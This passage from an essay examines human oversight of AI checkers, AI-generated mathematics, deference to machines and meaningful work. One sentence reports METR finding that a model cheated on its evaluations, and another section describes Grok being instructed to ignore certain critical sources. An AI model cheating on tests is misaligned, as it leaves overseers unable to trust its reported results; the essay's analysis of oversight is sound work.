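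It isn't clear that this did any harm. Developers didn't reverse a larger share of changes than before, and follow-up fixes didn't become more common. Some of the old reviews may have been unnecessary, or the automated reviewers may have caught what people used to catch. But these measures could miss faults that take years to appear, and this was a single company that was unusually enthusiastic about AI.

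Public code shows a similar pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined the open-source projects of 224 organisations that work on AI. People reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no trace of AI. They reviewed slightly fewer of the changes that did, though this gap disappeared when the figures were weighted by contributor. The large drop was in changes from people who run fleets of AI agents, where the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. In a survey of 239 developers for *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 77.8% said they had more changes to review since AI-written ones became common.

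Many AI systems already depend on people to catch their errors. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 AI agent systems in use, 74% of which relied mainly on human evaluation. It also cites a test of two systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 points. To reach the same reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. The system that needed less review was presumably better at signalling which answers were doubtful. That ability could save overseers more time than a small gain in accuracy.

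Some systems are hard to test. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, reported in June 2026 that a model's results were hard to score because the model had cheated.

### When the law requires an overseer

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Developers were due to comply from August 2026, but an amendment that took effect that July postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to the National Law Review. The Act would probably count a system that decides who qualifies for public benefits as high-risk, but not one that answers the voter's questions about her fire service.

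Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, has argued that rules of this kind often fail. People can't reliably do what the rules expect of them, and the promise of a human overseer makes it easier for an agency to adopt a faulty system. When something goes wrong, the blame may fall on the official who approved the output, although other people chose and built the system. Green proposes that before agencies adopt a system, they should have to show evidence that people can oversee it.

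His criticism fits the evidence on over-reliance, since people who know that an AI system makes mistakes still follow many of its wrong answers. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a paper on catastrophic risks, adds that a reviewer's approval is mostly a formality unless she has evidence she can use, enough time to study it, the authority to intervene and a way to change the outcome. Article 14 deals mainly with evidence and authority. An official who must approve 200 decisions in an eight-hour day has less than two and a half minutes for each, however well the developer has designed the system. A legal limit on the number of decisions per overseer would probably help her more than a duty to stay aware of automation bias.

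### Who owns the checker

Even if an overseer has enough time and skill, the checker's owner still chooses its sources, its instructions and the threshold for calling a claim supported. In February 2025, users of Grok, a chatbot built by Elon Musk's company, found that it had been instructed to ignore sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. The company reversed the change and said an employee had made it without approval. Users caught this because they could get Grok to show them its instructions. A bias that a developer trained into the model would be much harder to find.

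Moldoveanu and Baum (2026), in *Adversarial Social Epistemology for Assemblies of Humans and Large Language Models*, argue that people often have private reasons to distort public claims, and can exploit the trust that institutions and certificates normally earn. Someone who controls a trusted checker is in a good position to do this. A random audit would probably miss the distortion if it were limited to one narrow subject. If that subject made up 1 in 10,000 questions, 300 random checks would have about a 3% chance of including even one such question. An auditor would do better to test the subjects in which the person controlling the checker has a stake.

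Competition between firms may not solve the problem. Catalini and colleagues expect reliable verification to end up with a few large firms, because only they could afford to insure the results. They also expect firms to do too little verification, since each pays the full cost of its own checking while others share the benefit. They want strict liability for the harm that AI systems cause. They also favor models that anyone can download and examine, because outsiders can then test a developer's claims, though they acknowledge that open models make deliberate misuse easier.

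### Several checkers or one

One safeguard is to have several checkers with different owners. Suppose three checkers are each wrong on about 5% of claims, and their errors are independent. A majority will be wrong on only about 0.7% of claims. The checkers will disagree on about 14%, and people can look into those. All three will be wrong on only about 1 claim in 8,000.

Suppose each checker is still wrong 5% of the time, but a shared fault, such as the same mistaken source, misleads all three on 3% of claims. The majority is then wrong about 3.1% of the time, and an overseer who looks only at disagreements will miss nearly all of these errors because they are unanimous. The checkers also disagree on only about 6% of claims, less than half as often as the independent three. Anyone who took agreement as a sign of reliability would therefore trust these checkers more, even though their majority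 is wrong over four times as often.

Checkers' independence matters more than their number. Carro and colleagues found that groups of human judges who read a debate and then took a weighted vote improved from 45.8% to 65.3%, more than single judges did. Adding AI judges produced no significant gain, perhaps because the models made similar mistakes.

Having checkers with separate owners protects better against capture than against shared mistakes. An owner who skews the verdicts about himself can't easily make his rivals do the same, so users could notice the difference. But they would have to compare checkers, and in He, Horne and Nevo's headline experiment, most people who could choose a chatbot picked the one that matched their politics. Someone would also have to investigate the disagreements. If three independent checkers handled the same million claims a day, they would disagree on more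 than 140,000, too many for any newsroom or regulator to examine.

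## Whether invention and the choice of questions stay human

A checker can examine only the claims it is given. It can confirm that a new rota would keep twenty firefighters on duty day and night, but a fire chief had to think of the rota first. This is the creativity counterargument to the worry that people will merely ask and obey. Checking doesn't produce hypotheses, designs or questions, so these will still come from people even if machines judge them all. *Notes on a sociology of generative knowledge* (Granata, 2025) describes research with AI in roughly this way. Investigators raise the questions, frame the problem and interpret the results, while AI systems find patterns at a scale and speed that no unaided person could match.

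In *Will AIs Take All Our Jobs and End Human History* (2023), Stephen Wolfram, a physicist who runs a software company, argues that AI can be creative but has no goals of its own. He calls creativity "surprisingly easy to get", since adding a little randomness to a computation often produces something original. But once started, a computation follows its rules, and in his view its direction has to come from outside. People get their goals from biological evolution and their culture, a history that programs don't share. Wolfram also expects that there will always be something new to do. Many processes, including social ones, have outcomes that no shortcut can predict, so sooner or later something happens that existing automation doesn't cover.

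Unpredictability guarantees new problems, but people may not be the ones who notice or solve them. Wolfram's argument about goals is stronger, though he admits it holds "almost by definition", and it could be true even if very few people had anything to do. For example, a health minister who tells an AI system to reduce deaths from malaria has supplied the goal. The system could then choose which drugs, mosquitoes and villages to study, and such choices are most of what researchers mean by asking questions.

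Part of the difficulty is that "creativity" covers several abilities: producing candidate answers, recognising good questions, and caring about the answers. A malaria researcher may think of a molecule that could kill the parasite, see that the parasite's dormant stage in the liver deserves more study than it gets, and care whether children die of malaria. A machine could produce candidates without recognising good questions or caring about the answers.

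### Generating and checking

Cheap checking does most to automate the production of candidates. Suppose an engineer wants a lighter beam for a footbridge.

1. She writes a test that a program can run, such as whether a beam carries five tonnes and weighs less than the present one.
2. A model proposes thousands of beams, most of them bad.
3. The checker tests each beam and rejects the failures.
4. The program keeps the beams that pass, and the model produces variations on the best of them.
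5. Developers train the model on the results, so that more of its proposals pass next time.

If each proposal has an independent chance q of passing, the chance that at least one of n proposals passes is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

If each proposal has a one in a thousand chance of success, a thousand proposals give a 63% chance of at least one success, and 5,000 give more than 99%. A model that designs poorly can therefore still invent something, as long as proposals take few resources to make and check.

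The checker has to be very accurate, though. If it wrongly passes 1% of the bad beams, out of 100,000 proposals it will pass about 100 good beams and 999 bad ones, and only 9% of the apparent successes will be real. A proof checker makes almost no such mistakes, so mathematics suits the method well. In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues have AI systems write formal proofs to make up for the unreliability of language models.

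Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve system follows the first four steps. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), Google's Gemini model writes computer programs, sometimes hundreds of lines long, that try to solve a mathematical problem, and AlphaEvolve then evolves them in search of the best solution. Four mathematicians, including Terence Tao, gave it a new problem every day or two for a few months and found that it did better when their prompts were encouraging.

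The fifth step often takes the form of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model attempts the same problem several times, say 16, and a program gives each attempt a reward r of 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. In one common method, training then makes each attempt more or less likely in proportion to

r − r̄,

where r̄ is the average reward on that problem. If 4 of the 16 attempts pass, r̄ is 0.25, so each success counts +0.75 and each failure −0.25. Nobody has to read any of them.

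If all 16 attempts fail, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing. When the chance of success is one in a thousand, this happens about 98% of the time, so developers need problems that the model sometimes solves, and harder ones as it improves. Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you* recalls that five years ago an OpenAI model scored 55% on simple word problems, on which children aged 9 to 12 scored 60%. Later OpenAI models moved on to university entrance tests and then to competition problems. If training raises q, the chance of success, from one in a thousand to one in a hundred, a hundred proposals will produce as many successes on average as a thousand did before.

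So where checking is easy and reliable, the creativity counterargument is weaker. But the engineer still had to write the test, and the model learns only what the test rewards. A beam can pass the test and still be impossible to weld, and rewarding a model for correct proofs doesn't teach it to write proofs that anyone can follow. It's also unclear how far the method extends beyond tests that a program can run. Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math* reports that reinforcement learning can tackle tasks that are hard to verify, but this is an investor's account, and its example is still mathematics.

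### Hundreds of new theorems

In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten of the many hundreds of open problems left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. The claim was almost immediately shown to be false because, as The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains, the model had found solutions that mathematicians had already published.

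A year later, on 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results, nearly all the work of an unreleased model. Nobody could attribute these results to a literature search. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, the company says in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), a post by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reports that most results came from a single prompt to solve the problem in full even if it was "open".

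One manuscript is about multiplying matrices (square tables of numbers), an operation that takes up much of the world's computing. It claims that the work grows no faster than about the 2.25th power of the table's width, down from a previous record of about 2.37. Doubling the width would then multiply the work by 4.8 instead of 5.2. The gain appears only for enormous tables, so nobody can use it yet. Another manuscript is about the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. It doesn't prove the hypothesis, but one mathematician said that a person who had done as much would have won a Fields Medal, the most prestigious prize in mathematics.

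About 42% of the main results in OpenAI's release have a formal proof in Lean, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Readers have to rely on the written argument for the rest. A day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because one had a sign error and the other two depended on it. None of the three had a Lean proof. OpenAI also revised 14 others. These 17 are only 2.4% of the manuscripts, but the share with errors is probably higher, because specialists need months to read them all. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be right or fixable and some to contain serious mistakes. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in number theory and found seven relevant and only one formally verified, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a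 retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

A Lean proof doesn't always help people understand the paper that comes with it. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid motion that carries a million-dollar prize. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge compared the paper with the Lean code and found that they didn't match. Hansen thinks the code contains a correct solution, but a different one from the paper's, and OpenAI concedes that its models may have produced two solutions. In late October the company claimed a partial solution to another of the prize problems, but it is withholding the 1,147-page proof while five physicists decide what to do with it, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Even a correct proof of this length may add little to what people know until somebody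 can explain it.

It is also hard to say how much of the invention was the machine's, because some of the ideas may have come from recent human work. Francesco Fournier-Facio, a mathematician, told Scientific American that two earlier papers by people had prepared the way for one of the results OpenAI announced in August. Two mathematicians working on Navier–Stokes alleged that OpenAI had used their data and ideas, which the company denies. But human mathematicians also build on one another's papers, and people who had everything they needed have often failed to find the last steps of a proof. At least in mathematics, it is no longer tenable to claim that machines can only judge candidates, not produce them.

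### How often the machines succeed

OpenAI's model attempted roughly 4,000 problems, and the company published only the results it judged significant enough, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. The manuscripts alone don't show how often the model fails. If each of the 372 groups answers one problem, the model succeeded on about 9%, or somewhat more if OpenAI left out lesser results. Sutherland wants the company to publish the problems the model failed to solve as well.

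For *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, tested AI systems on unsolved Erdős problems in September 2026. At its request, Thomas Bloom, who maintains a catalogue of Erdős's problems, chose the 68 out of 652 that he thought both important and difficult. Each system had one attempt at each problem, with up to $300 and 72 hours to produce a Lean proof or disproof. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra, then OpenAI's flagship model, solved two problems, and four other leading models solved none.

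Epoch AI then gave Astra more attempts, with larger budgets and various set-ups. It solved three more problems, for a total of five.

| Erdős problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The successful attempts were cheap, but all the attempts together cost more than $220,000, or about $44,000 per problem solved, because nobody knew in advance which problems Astra could solve. The generate-and-check arithmetic is also limited because it assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success. Astra solved problems 74 and 126 every time, while 172 attempts on problems outside the table produced no verified proof. For many of those problems, the chance per attempt may be so close to zero that a thousand more attempts would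 all fail.

This test is harder than ordinary mathematics because it requires a formal proof. When an OpenAI model settled another of Erdős's conjectures, the written proof took 18 pages, but the Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to prove from scratch a deep result that the paper could cite. On some problems, Astra may therefore have failed to formalise a proof rather than to find one. Epoch AI concludes that AI breakthroughs in mathematics are "real but still fairly uncommon".

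### Who chose the problems

Earlier in 2026, eleven mathematicians set up a test called First Proof. They took ten lemmas, which are smaller results used to prove a larger one, from their own unreleased papers and gave AI companies a week to prove them. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* reports that five of the proofs from OpenAI's model appeared to be correct.

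| Test | Who chose the problems | Result |
|---|---|---|
| First Proof | The eleven mathematicians, from their own papers | 5 of 10 apparently correct (OpenAI's model) |
| FrontierMath Erdős | Bloom, from problems that Erdős posed | 2 of 68 (GPT-6 Astra) |
| OpenAI's October release | OpenAI staff, from unsolved research problems | 372 groups of results from about 4,000 problems |

As far as anyone has confirmed, people chose the problems in all three cases. For OpenAI's release, ČT24's *AI vyřešila stovky matematických problémů, tvrdí OpenAI. Vědci protestují* cites a New York Times report that the company's team built new test sets from unsolved problems in the hardest areas of research after its models had mastered competition problems. But several mathematicians told Scientific American that some of the questions were so specific, or so contrary to what experts believed, that they doubted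 anyone at OpenAI had thought of them. They suspect the model posed these itself. According to Infobae, OpenAI didn't answer the magazine's question about this.

If they are right, this would be the first sign in this material of a machine finding its own questions. Finding questions is still easier than recognising good ones. A program can combine definitions at random and produce millions of unsolved problems that nobody has reason to care about. Bloom's selection, which Epoch AI calls highly subjective, required him to know which problems had changed how people thought about a subject. In *Slopocalypse* (2026), the physicist Peter Woit argues that new understanding is what matters, and that solving problems was only ever a proxy for it. A model trained to maximise the number of solved problems would get better at solving them, but not necessarily at producing new understanding.

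The generate-and-check method could partly work for questions too. Software could reject questions that the literature already answers or that a model solves in a minute, and favour those whose answers would settle several other open problems. These tests would remove many poor questions. But the test that matters is whether a question turns out to be fruitful, and that may take twenty years, so a model would get very little feedback from it. Developers could instead train the model to predict experts' opinions, but it would then learn the experts' present taste, including their blind spots. Mowshowitz quotes the economist Joshua Gans, who thinks nobody can yet show that AI is better at conjectures, but that it will probably not take long.

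People may also become worse at choosing questions if machines do the solving. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* argues that working on a difficult problem can produce new techniques and further questions. A mathematician who spends three years failing to prove something often learns why it is hard, and may find a better question than the one she started with. If she instead reads a proof that a machine produced in three hours, she misses those failures. The evidence on deskilling in programming suggests the same effect, since the people who handed over the most work understood it least, but no one has tested this on mathematicians.

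Even when people choose the questions, they may not be the same people who used to choose them. A group of leading mathematicians that advises companies on how to release such results had asked them to stop testing unreleased models on advanced problems. OpenAI consulted the group and published anyway. According to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*, OpenAI says it turned its model on the million-dollar prize problems after hearing that Anthropic had solved at least one, and it put millions of dollars of computing into the effort. Wolfram is right that the goal came from outside the machine, but it came from a rivalry between two companies, and the mathematicians who had spent decades on these questions had little say.

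### Automated research

Outside mathematics, research involves more steps that no program can score. In a September 2026 post called *Research acceleration*, OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that does well-defined research tasks under human direction that would take a skilled person a few days. It added that "people still set our research priorities". OpenAI took these measurements of its system itself. Help Net Security, a trade publication, noted that more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours still needed a person to step in.

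An independent test by Kirgis and colleagues, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), gives some idea of where people are needed. They gave AI agents the research questions behind two unpublished papers on AI. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors judged both results and rejected them. A second run on one of the papers, using another company's model, ended much the same way.

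Two cases are very few, and researchers may judge rival answers to their own questions harshly. Still, we would expect this pattern from the generate-and-check method. Code either runs or fails, so models get plenty of practice at writing code that runs. But other researchers have to judge whether an experiment answers the question and whether the finding deserves a paper. If models can learn that judgement from reviews and rejections, this gap will narrow. OpenAI is aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

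People may still set research priorities long after that, but this is less reassuring than it sounds. A laboratory with 500 researchers might need ten people to set priorities once machines carry out the projects. The other 490 had also made choices, such as which odd result to follow up and which method to abandon. The ten would presumably have learned to choose well by spending years on the kind of work the interns now do.

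Caring about the answer remains the most clearly human part of invention. Philosophers haven't settled whether AI systems have experiences, but if they don't, a system can search for a malaria drug for a year without caring whether it finds one. Yet caring takes no special skill, and it doesn't by itself give people control over what happens. A sick child's parents care more about a cure than anyone in the laboratory does, and they have almost no influence over which cures it looks for. Caring gives people a role only if those who direct the machines ask them what they want, and nothing about how invention works requires this.

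### People who work beside a strong machine

The creativity counterargument is about whether people or machines will do the inventing, but machines can also change how inventive people are. The older evidence on this is fairly encouraging. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players of the board game Go. Shin and colleagues, in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (2023), used a strong Go program to rate professional players' moves over several decades. After machines overtook them, the professionals made better decisions and played more moves that hadn't appeared in earlier games. These new moves tended to be good.

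Players may have memorised some of the new moves from the programs rather than invented them. Go's rules also define winning, so nobody has to choose the question, an advantage few fields share. Players had to make their decisions in official games without a machine's help, so, like the programmers who asked for explanations and did well on the quiz, they had a reason to understand what they had learned from the programs.

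Doshi and Hauser, in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content* (2024), had people write very short stories, some with ideas from an AI system and some without. Readers rated the stories written with AI ideas as more creative on average, and the less creative writers gained the most. But those stories were also more alike, so although each writer had a reason to accept the help, the collection as a whole became less varied.

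Both studies used systems that are now old, and later work suggests that the loss of variety isn't inevitable. In *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas*, Ashkinaze and colleagues showed people examples from ChatGPT and from earlier participants before asking for their ideas. Seeing many AI examples made the ideas more varied collectively, but not more creative individually. The different tasks may explain the different results. A story writer who gets an opening idea tends to build on it, while someone who has seen a list of uses for a brick may try to think of one that isn't on it.

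For research, a loss of variety could matter more than a gain in average quality. If 100 laboratories looking for the cause of a disease each test their own hypothesis, with an independent 1% chance of being right, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them finds the cause. If they all test the hypothesis that one AI system ranks highest, which has a 5% chance of being right, the group's chance is only 5%, even though each laboratory's own chance is five times higher. Real laboratories follow fashions and often test the same idea, so they already do worse than 63%. They might do better if an AI system assigned each of them a different promising hypothesis, but they would have to agree to this, and most of them would be working on something other than the system's first choice.

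## Why a verified fact does not settle a decision

After a laboratory finds the cause of a disease and a checker confirms it, a health service still has to decide whether the treatment is worth its price. Getting from "this is true" to "do this" requires a second premise about what matters and how much. People who worry that we will only ask AI systems questions and obey the answers overlook this premise. For simple choices, a formula shows where it comes in.

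### A 20% chance of flooding

Suppose a family lives beside a river, and a checker confirms a forecaster's estimate that there is a 20% chance of a flood tonight. This means that floods came on about one in five of the past nights for which she gave a 20% chance.

Let p be the chance of a flood, F the cost of acting needlessly (a bad night in a school gym) and M the cost of failing to act (a rescue by boat, or worse). Leaving costs the family (1 − p)F on average, because the trip is wasted only if no flood comes. Staying costs pM on average. The family should leave when pM is greater than (1 − p)F, which is the same as

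p > F/(F + M).

| F | M | Threshold | Average cost of leaving | Average cost of staying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 5% | 0.8 | 3.8 |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 0.8 | 0.2 |

The forecast is 20% in both rows, but a family facing the losses in the first row should leave and a family facing those in the second should stay. Some differences between households may be factual, such as how deep the water would get in a bungalow, and the checker could help with those. But two neighbours in identical houses can agree on every fact and still weigh the losses differently, because one dreads a small risk to her life and the other dreads leaving her horses.

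Better forecasts would make these differences matter less. If the forecaster could say 1% or 98% instead of 20%, both neighbours would do the same thing, since 1% is below both thresholds and 98% is above them. So better checking would settle some decisions that now depend on values. It would help less where people want different things, as in the argument over the fire stations and the stadium.

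The formula also puts money, fear and death on one scale and averages over them. Some people reject that, and a checker can't prove them wrong.

### How much evidence is enough

In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists can't establish facts without making value judgments. If he is right, we can't simply leave the facts to machines and the values to people. No evidence makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. In Rudner's example, we rightly demand much more evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective.

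As in the flood example, the right threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does. If passing a false claim does 999 times as much harm as holding back a true one, a checker should label a claim "supported" only when it is at least 99.9% likely to be true. If it does four times as much harm, 80% is enough. The news checker RealTiCheck has an adjustable threshold of this kind, and somebody has to set it. No single setting suits everyone, because the same verdict may reach one reader who is idly curious and another who is about to take the drug.

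The obvious remedy is for the checker to give a probability and let each reader apply her own threshold. Rudner objected to a version of this proposal, arguing that stating a probability means accepting the hypothesis that the probability is correct. I don't find this objection decisive, because a machine can output a probability that nobody has declared accurate enough to use.

A better reply is that values affect the evidence before anyone calculates a probability. Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, shows that scientists face "inductive risk", the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis, at every stage of their work. Her main example is a study of dioxin, a toxic pollutant, that toxicologists at Dow Chemical published in 1978. They gave rats dioxin for two years and then looked for tumours on slides of their livers. Experts re-examined the slides in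 1980 for the US Environmental Protection Agency and in 1990 for the paper industry, and the number of tumours changed each time. In 1990 the seven pathologists couldn't agree, so they took majority votes.

A pathologist who calls every borderline growth harmless makes dioxin look safer than it may be, and her mistakes harm the public. If she calls them all cancerous, industry faces needless regulation. Maine relaxed its rules after the 1990 count. An AI system trained on any one set of these labels would classify borderline growths the same way, and its readers would see only a probability or a count.

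Scientists also disagreed about whether dioxin has a safe dose. The study had only 50 female rats at each dose. If a low dose caused cancer in one extra rat in a hundred, there would be about a 60% chance that none of the 50 got cancer from it, so seeing no effect proved little. Countries that assumed a safe dose set limits about 100 times higher than countries that didn't.

Douglas doesn't think values count as evidence, so wanting dioxin to be harmless is no reason to believe it is. She also accepts that when a mistake is very unlikely, its consequences hardly matter to the decision. An excellent checker would therefore need few value judgements to confirm that a council voted in March, but would still need them to interpret a slide that seven pathologists can't agree on.

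### When obeying is compatible with agency

People often want an instruction as well as the facts. If the police order the riverside families to leave, a family that obeys has let the police decide whether the danger is great enough to leave. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz spent much of his career on the question of what could justify subjecting one's will to someone else's in this way. The anarchist philosopher Robert Wolff thought that authority and moral autonomy were incompatible. *The Razian Response to Philosophical Anarchism* (Gur, 2024) sets Wolff's claim against Raz's answer.

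Raz, in *The Problem of Authority*, defends his service conception of authority. An authority is legitimate if people who follow its directives will act better on the reasons they already have than if they followed their own judgement. Drivers already have a reason to avoid collisions, and a law that tells everyone to keep left helps them do so. A directive should be based on the reasons people already have, and it replaces their own judgement about what those reasons require. Raz's view is the practical counterpart of the preemptionist view that a reliable machine's verdict should replace a user's own reasons for belief.

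By this test, the family can obey the evacuation order and keep its agency. The parents already wanted to keep their children alive, and the police know more than they do about the river and the roads. An equally accurate system that timed its orders to reduce an insurer's losses would fail the test, because the family doesn't share the insurer's reasons.

Raz makes an exception for matters where deciding for oneself is more important than deciding well. Choosing a spouse is a natural example. A machine that could predict happy marriages would be worth consulting, but it would have no authority to make the choice for anyone.

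This exception becomes more important as machines improve, because a better machine passes the first test on more subjects, until almost all the decisions left to people are ones the exception protects. Its boundary is also unclear. A patient might think she should be the one to decide whether to have another round of chemotherapy, even if she decides badly, while her brother thinks she should do what gives her the best chance. No checker can settle that disagreement, because it is about which decisions should be a person's own.

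### Asking a machine what is right

A woman who asks an AI system whether it would be wrong to move her father into a care home, and follows its answer, is deferring to it on a moral question. In *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), the philosopher Alison Hills argues that normal adults have strong reasons not to defer in this way. She thinks they should aim for moral understanding, which includes the ability to give and follow moral explanations and to draw moral conclusions. If the system's answer is that the move would be wrong, the woman may know this without knowing whether it would still be wrong if her father asked to go.

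Hills also thinks that an action has less moral worth if the person doing it doesn't grasp why it is right. Altepeter's *Becoming One's Own Moral Compass* quotes Hills's description of a virtuous person as "her own moral compass", rather than someone who merely has access to one. A good enough AI system would give everyone with a phone that access.

In *Moral Deference*, David Enoch defends deference on the ground that people are morally obliged, other things being equal, to minimise the risk of doing wrong. Suppose a doctor must give the last intensive-care bed to one of two patients. She knows that she gets such choices wrong one time in five, and that a colleague gets them wrong one time in twenty. If she uses her own judgement, she is four times as likely to wrong a patient as she would be if she deferred to her colleague. Enoch would say that she should defer, and that doing so can be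 admirable.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Hills accepts that a person should probably defer in some situations. Howell (2014), in *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, points out that deferring could almost always be the best choice available and still be worse than knowing the answer without deferring. A short reply to Hills, *Testimony and Moral Understanding* (2013), adds that ignoring reliable testimony doesn't produce moral understanding either. The daughter could accept the verdict tonight and spend the next month working out the reasons for it.

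I think Enoch is right about the doctor, but his argument gives less support to deferring to machines, because it requires some way of knowing that the source is more reliable. A machine that checks dates and votes can build up a track record, but contested moral questions have no agreed answers to score a machine against. A machine that agreed with a panel of ethicists 95% of the time would give the daughter a reason to defer only if she trusted the panel. She could still learn from it: if she stands to inherit her father's house, a machine with no stake might point out that her reasons all favour selling it.

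### Decisions that citizens can't follow

Raz's test measures how well people act. *Legitimacy Democracy and Razian Authority* argues that this is not an adequate test for political authorities, because a government also has to properly treat the people it coerces. In *The Threat of Algocracy*, Danaher gives the example of an inquiry that gets more accurate evidence by treating witnesses cruelly. Few people would call that inquiry legitimate, even though its results might be excellent.

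"Algocracy" is Danaher's word for a system of government in which algorithms organise the data and so shape what people in the system can do. It doesn't require machines to seize power. His argument has two premises:

- Legitimate public decisions must allow people to take part in them and to understand them.
- Growing reliance on algorithms leaves less room for both.

Danaher concludes that algocracy threatens legitimacy even when it works well. He compares it to an Amazon warehouse where software assigns each item to any free shelf. The workers know this saves space, but they can't find anything without the software. A citizen whom a tax algorithm selects for an audit would be in a similar position if she knew only that the algorithm catches more evaders. Danaher thinks she is entitled to examine the factors that led to her selection, though not every line of code.

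The first premise is demanding, since few people understand the tax code now. Danaher replies that our present dependence on experts is a compromise that we should overcome if we can. But he doesn't want to dismantle the algorithms, because they can collect taxes that pay for public services and might be less biased than officials. He considers human review, but reviewers couldn't follow some systems at all, and most citizens would need experts to explain the others, which would replace rule by algorithm with rule by experts.

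The threshold rule suggests a partial solution. Citizens may never be able to understand the model that predicts floods, but they can look at its track record and argue about whether a town should evacuate at a 5% or a 50% chance of flooding. A government could publish that threshold separately from the forecast and let a council vote on it. This would be impossible with a system that went straight from river data to "evacuate", because the threshold would be implicit in the model, and perhaps not even its developers could find it.

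### A machine that has learned what you want

An AI system that verifies facts could also learn people's values from their choices. Suppose a woman left home when the chance of a flood was 10% and stayed when it was 4%. If she weighed each harm by its probability, her threshold for leaving is between the two, so she thinks being caught in a flood is between 9 and 24 times as bad as leaving needlessly. When the chance is 20%, the system can tell her to leave based on her values rather than its developer's. It may even apply her values better than she would if she had to decide at three in the morning.

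This is a good answer to the objection that the system imposes values that aren't hers, and people may want nothing more for many routine decisions. She can still refuse its advice and correct it if it is wrong about her. But her past choices are an imperfect guide to her values. She may have stayed at 4% because her car had broken down, for example. If she then follows the system's advice for ten years, her recent choices will mostly reflect its recommendations, so it will be learning from its own output.

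Some decisions also change a person's values, so she has no settled values for the machine to learn beforehand. Someone who is deciding whether to have a child, or whether to give up her job to look after her father, is partly deciding what she will care about. If she leaves the decision to a prediction of what she would choose, the prediction may be correct, but she won't have formed the aim herself, and forming one's own aims is half of what agency means. Danaher similarly fears that if every citizen had a private AI assistant to explain the algorithms that affect them, people would receive their assistants' wisdom but no longer shape their own lives.

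Even perfect knowledge of everyone's values wouldn't settle what a group should do. Suppose three households must leave together or stay together. Each rates the harm of leaving needlessly at 1. One rates the harm of staying in a flood at 19, and the other two rate it at 1. If the chance of flooding is 20%, the majority would vote to stay, because two of the three would leave only if the chance were above 50%. Adding up the harms favors leaving, because the total is 3 for leaving needlessly and 21 for staying in a flood, which makes leaving better whenever the chance is above 12.5%. An AI system can do both calculations, but the households have to decide which one to use.

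## What makes work meaningful and what automatic checking would remove

Even if people keep the final decision, making it may take them only a minute. Someone whose job was to ask a machine questions and approve its answers would still have a role, but perhaps no reason to value the work beyond the pay. Whether they would have such a reason depends on what makes work worth valuing.

### A reporter who covers the council

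*Automation, work and the achievement gap* (Danaher and Nyholm, 2020) builds on the philosopher Susan Wolf's view that a person's life is meaningful if she is passionate about what she does and other people can also recognise it as valuable. From this, the paper derives two minimum conditions for meaningful work: the workplace must produce something valuable, and so must the worker's own tasks. The worker must also see that value herself. A trader who loves arranging illegal arms deals fails the first condition, but she would pass if she did much the same tasks to finance healthcare in poor countries.

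A local reporter might hear that the fire service has shrunk by a third, spend a week comparing payrolls with rotas and persuading firefighters to talk, and find that the true figure is a fifth. If the records were online, an automatic checker could give her that figure in minutes. Her newspaper would still be valuable, perhaps more so because it would print fewer mistakes, but her own part in producing it would change.

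She would get much less practice at comparing documents, so that skill would probably fade. Her interviewing skill would survive, since no archive contains what a firefighter hasn't yet told anyone. A checker that only marked her conclusions after she had reached them might even make her better with documents, as AI feedback helped people who were practising empathy.

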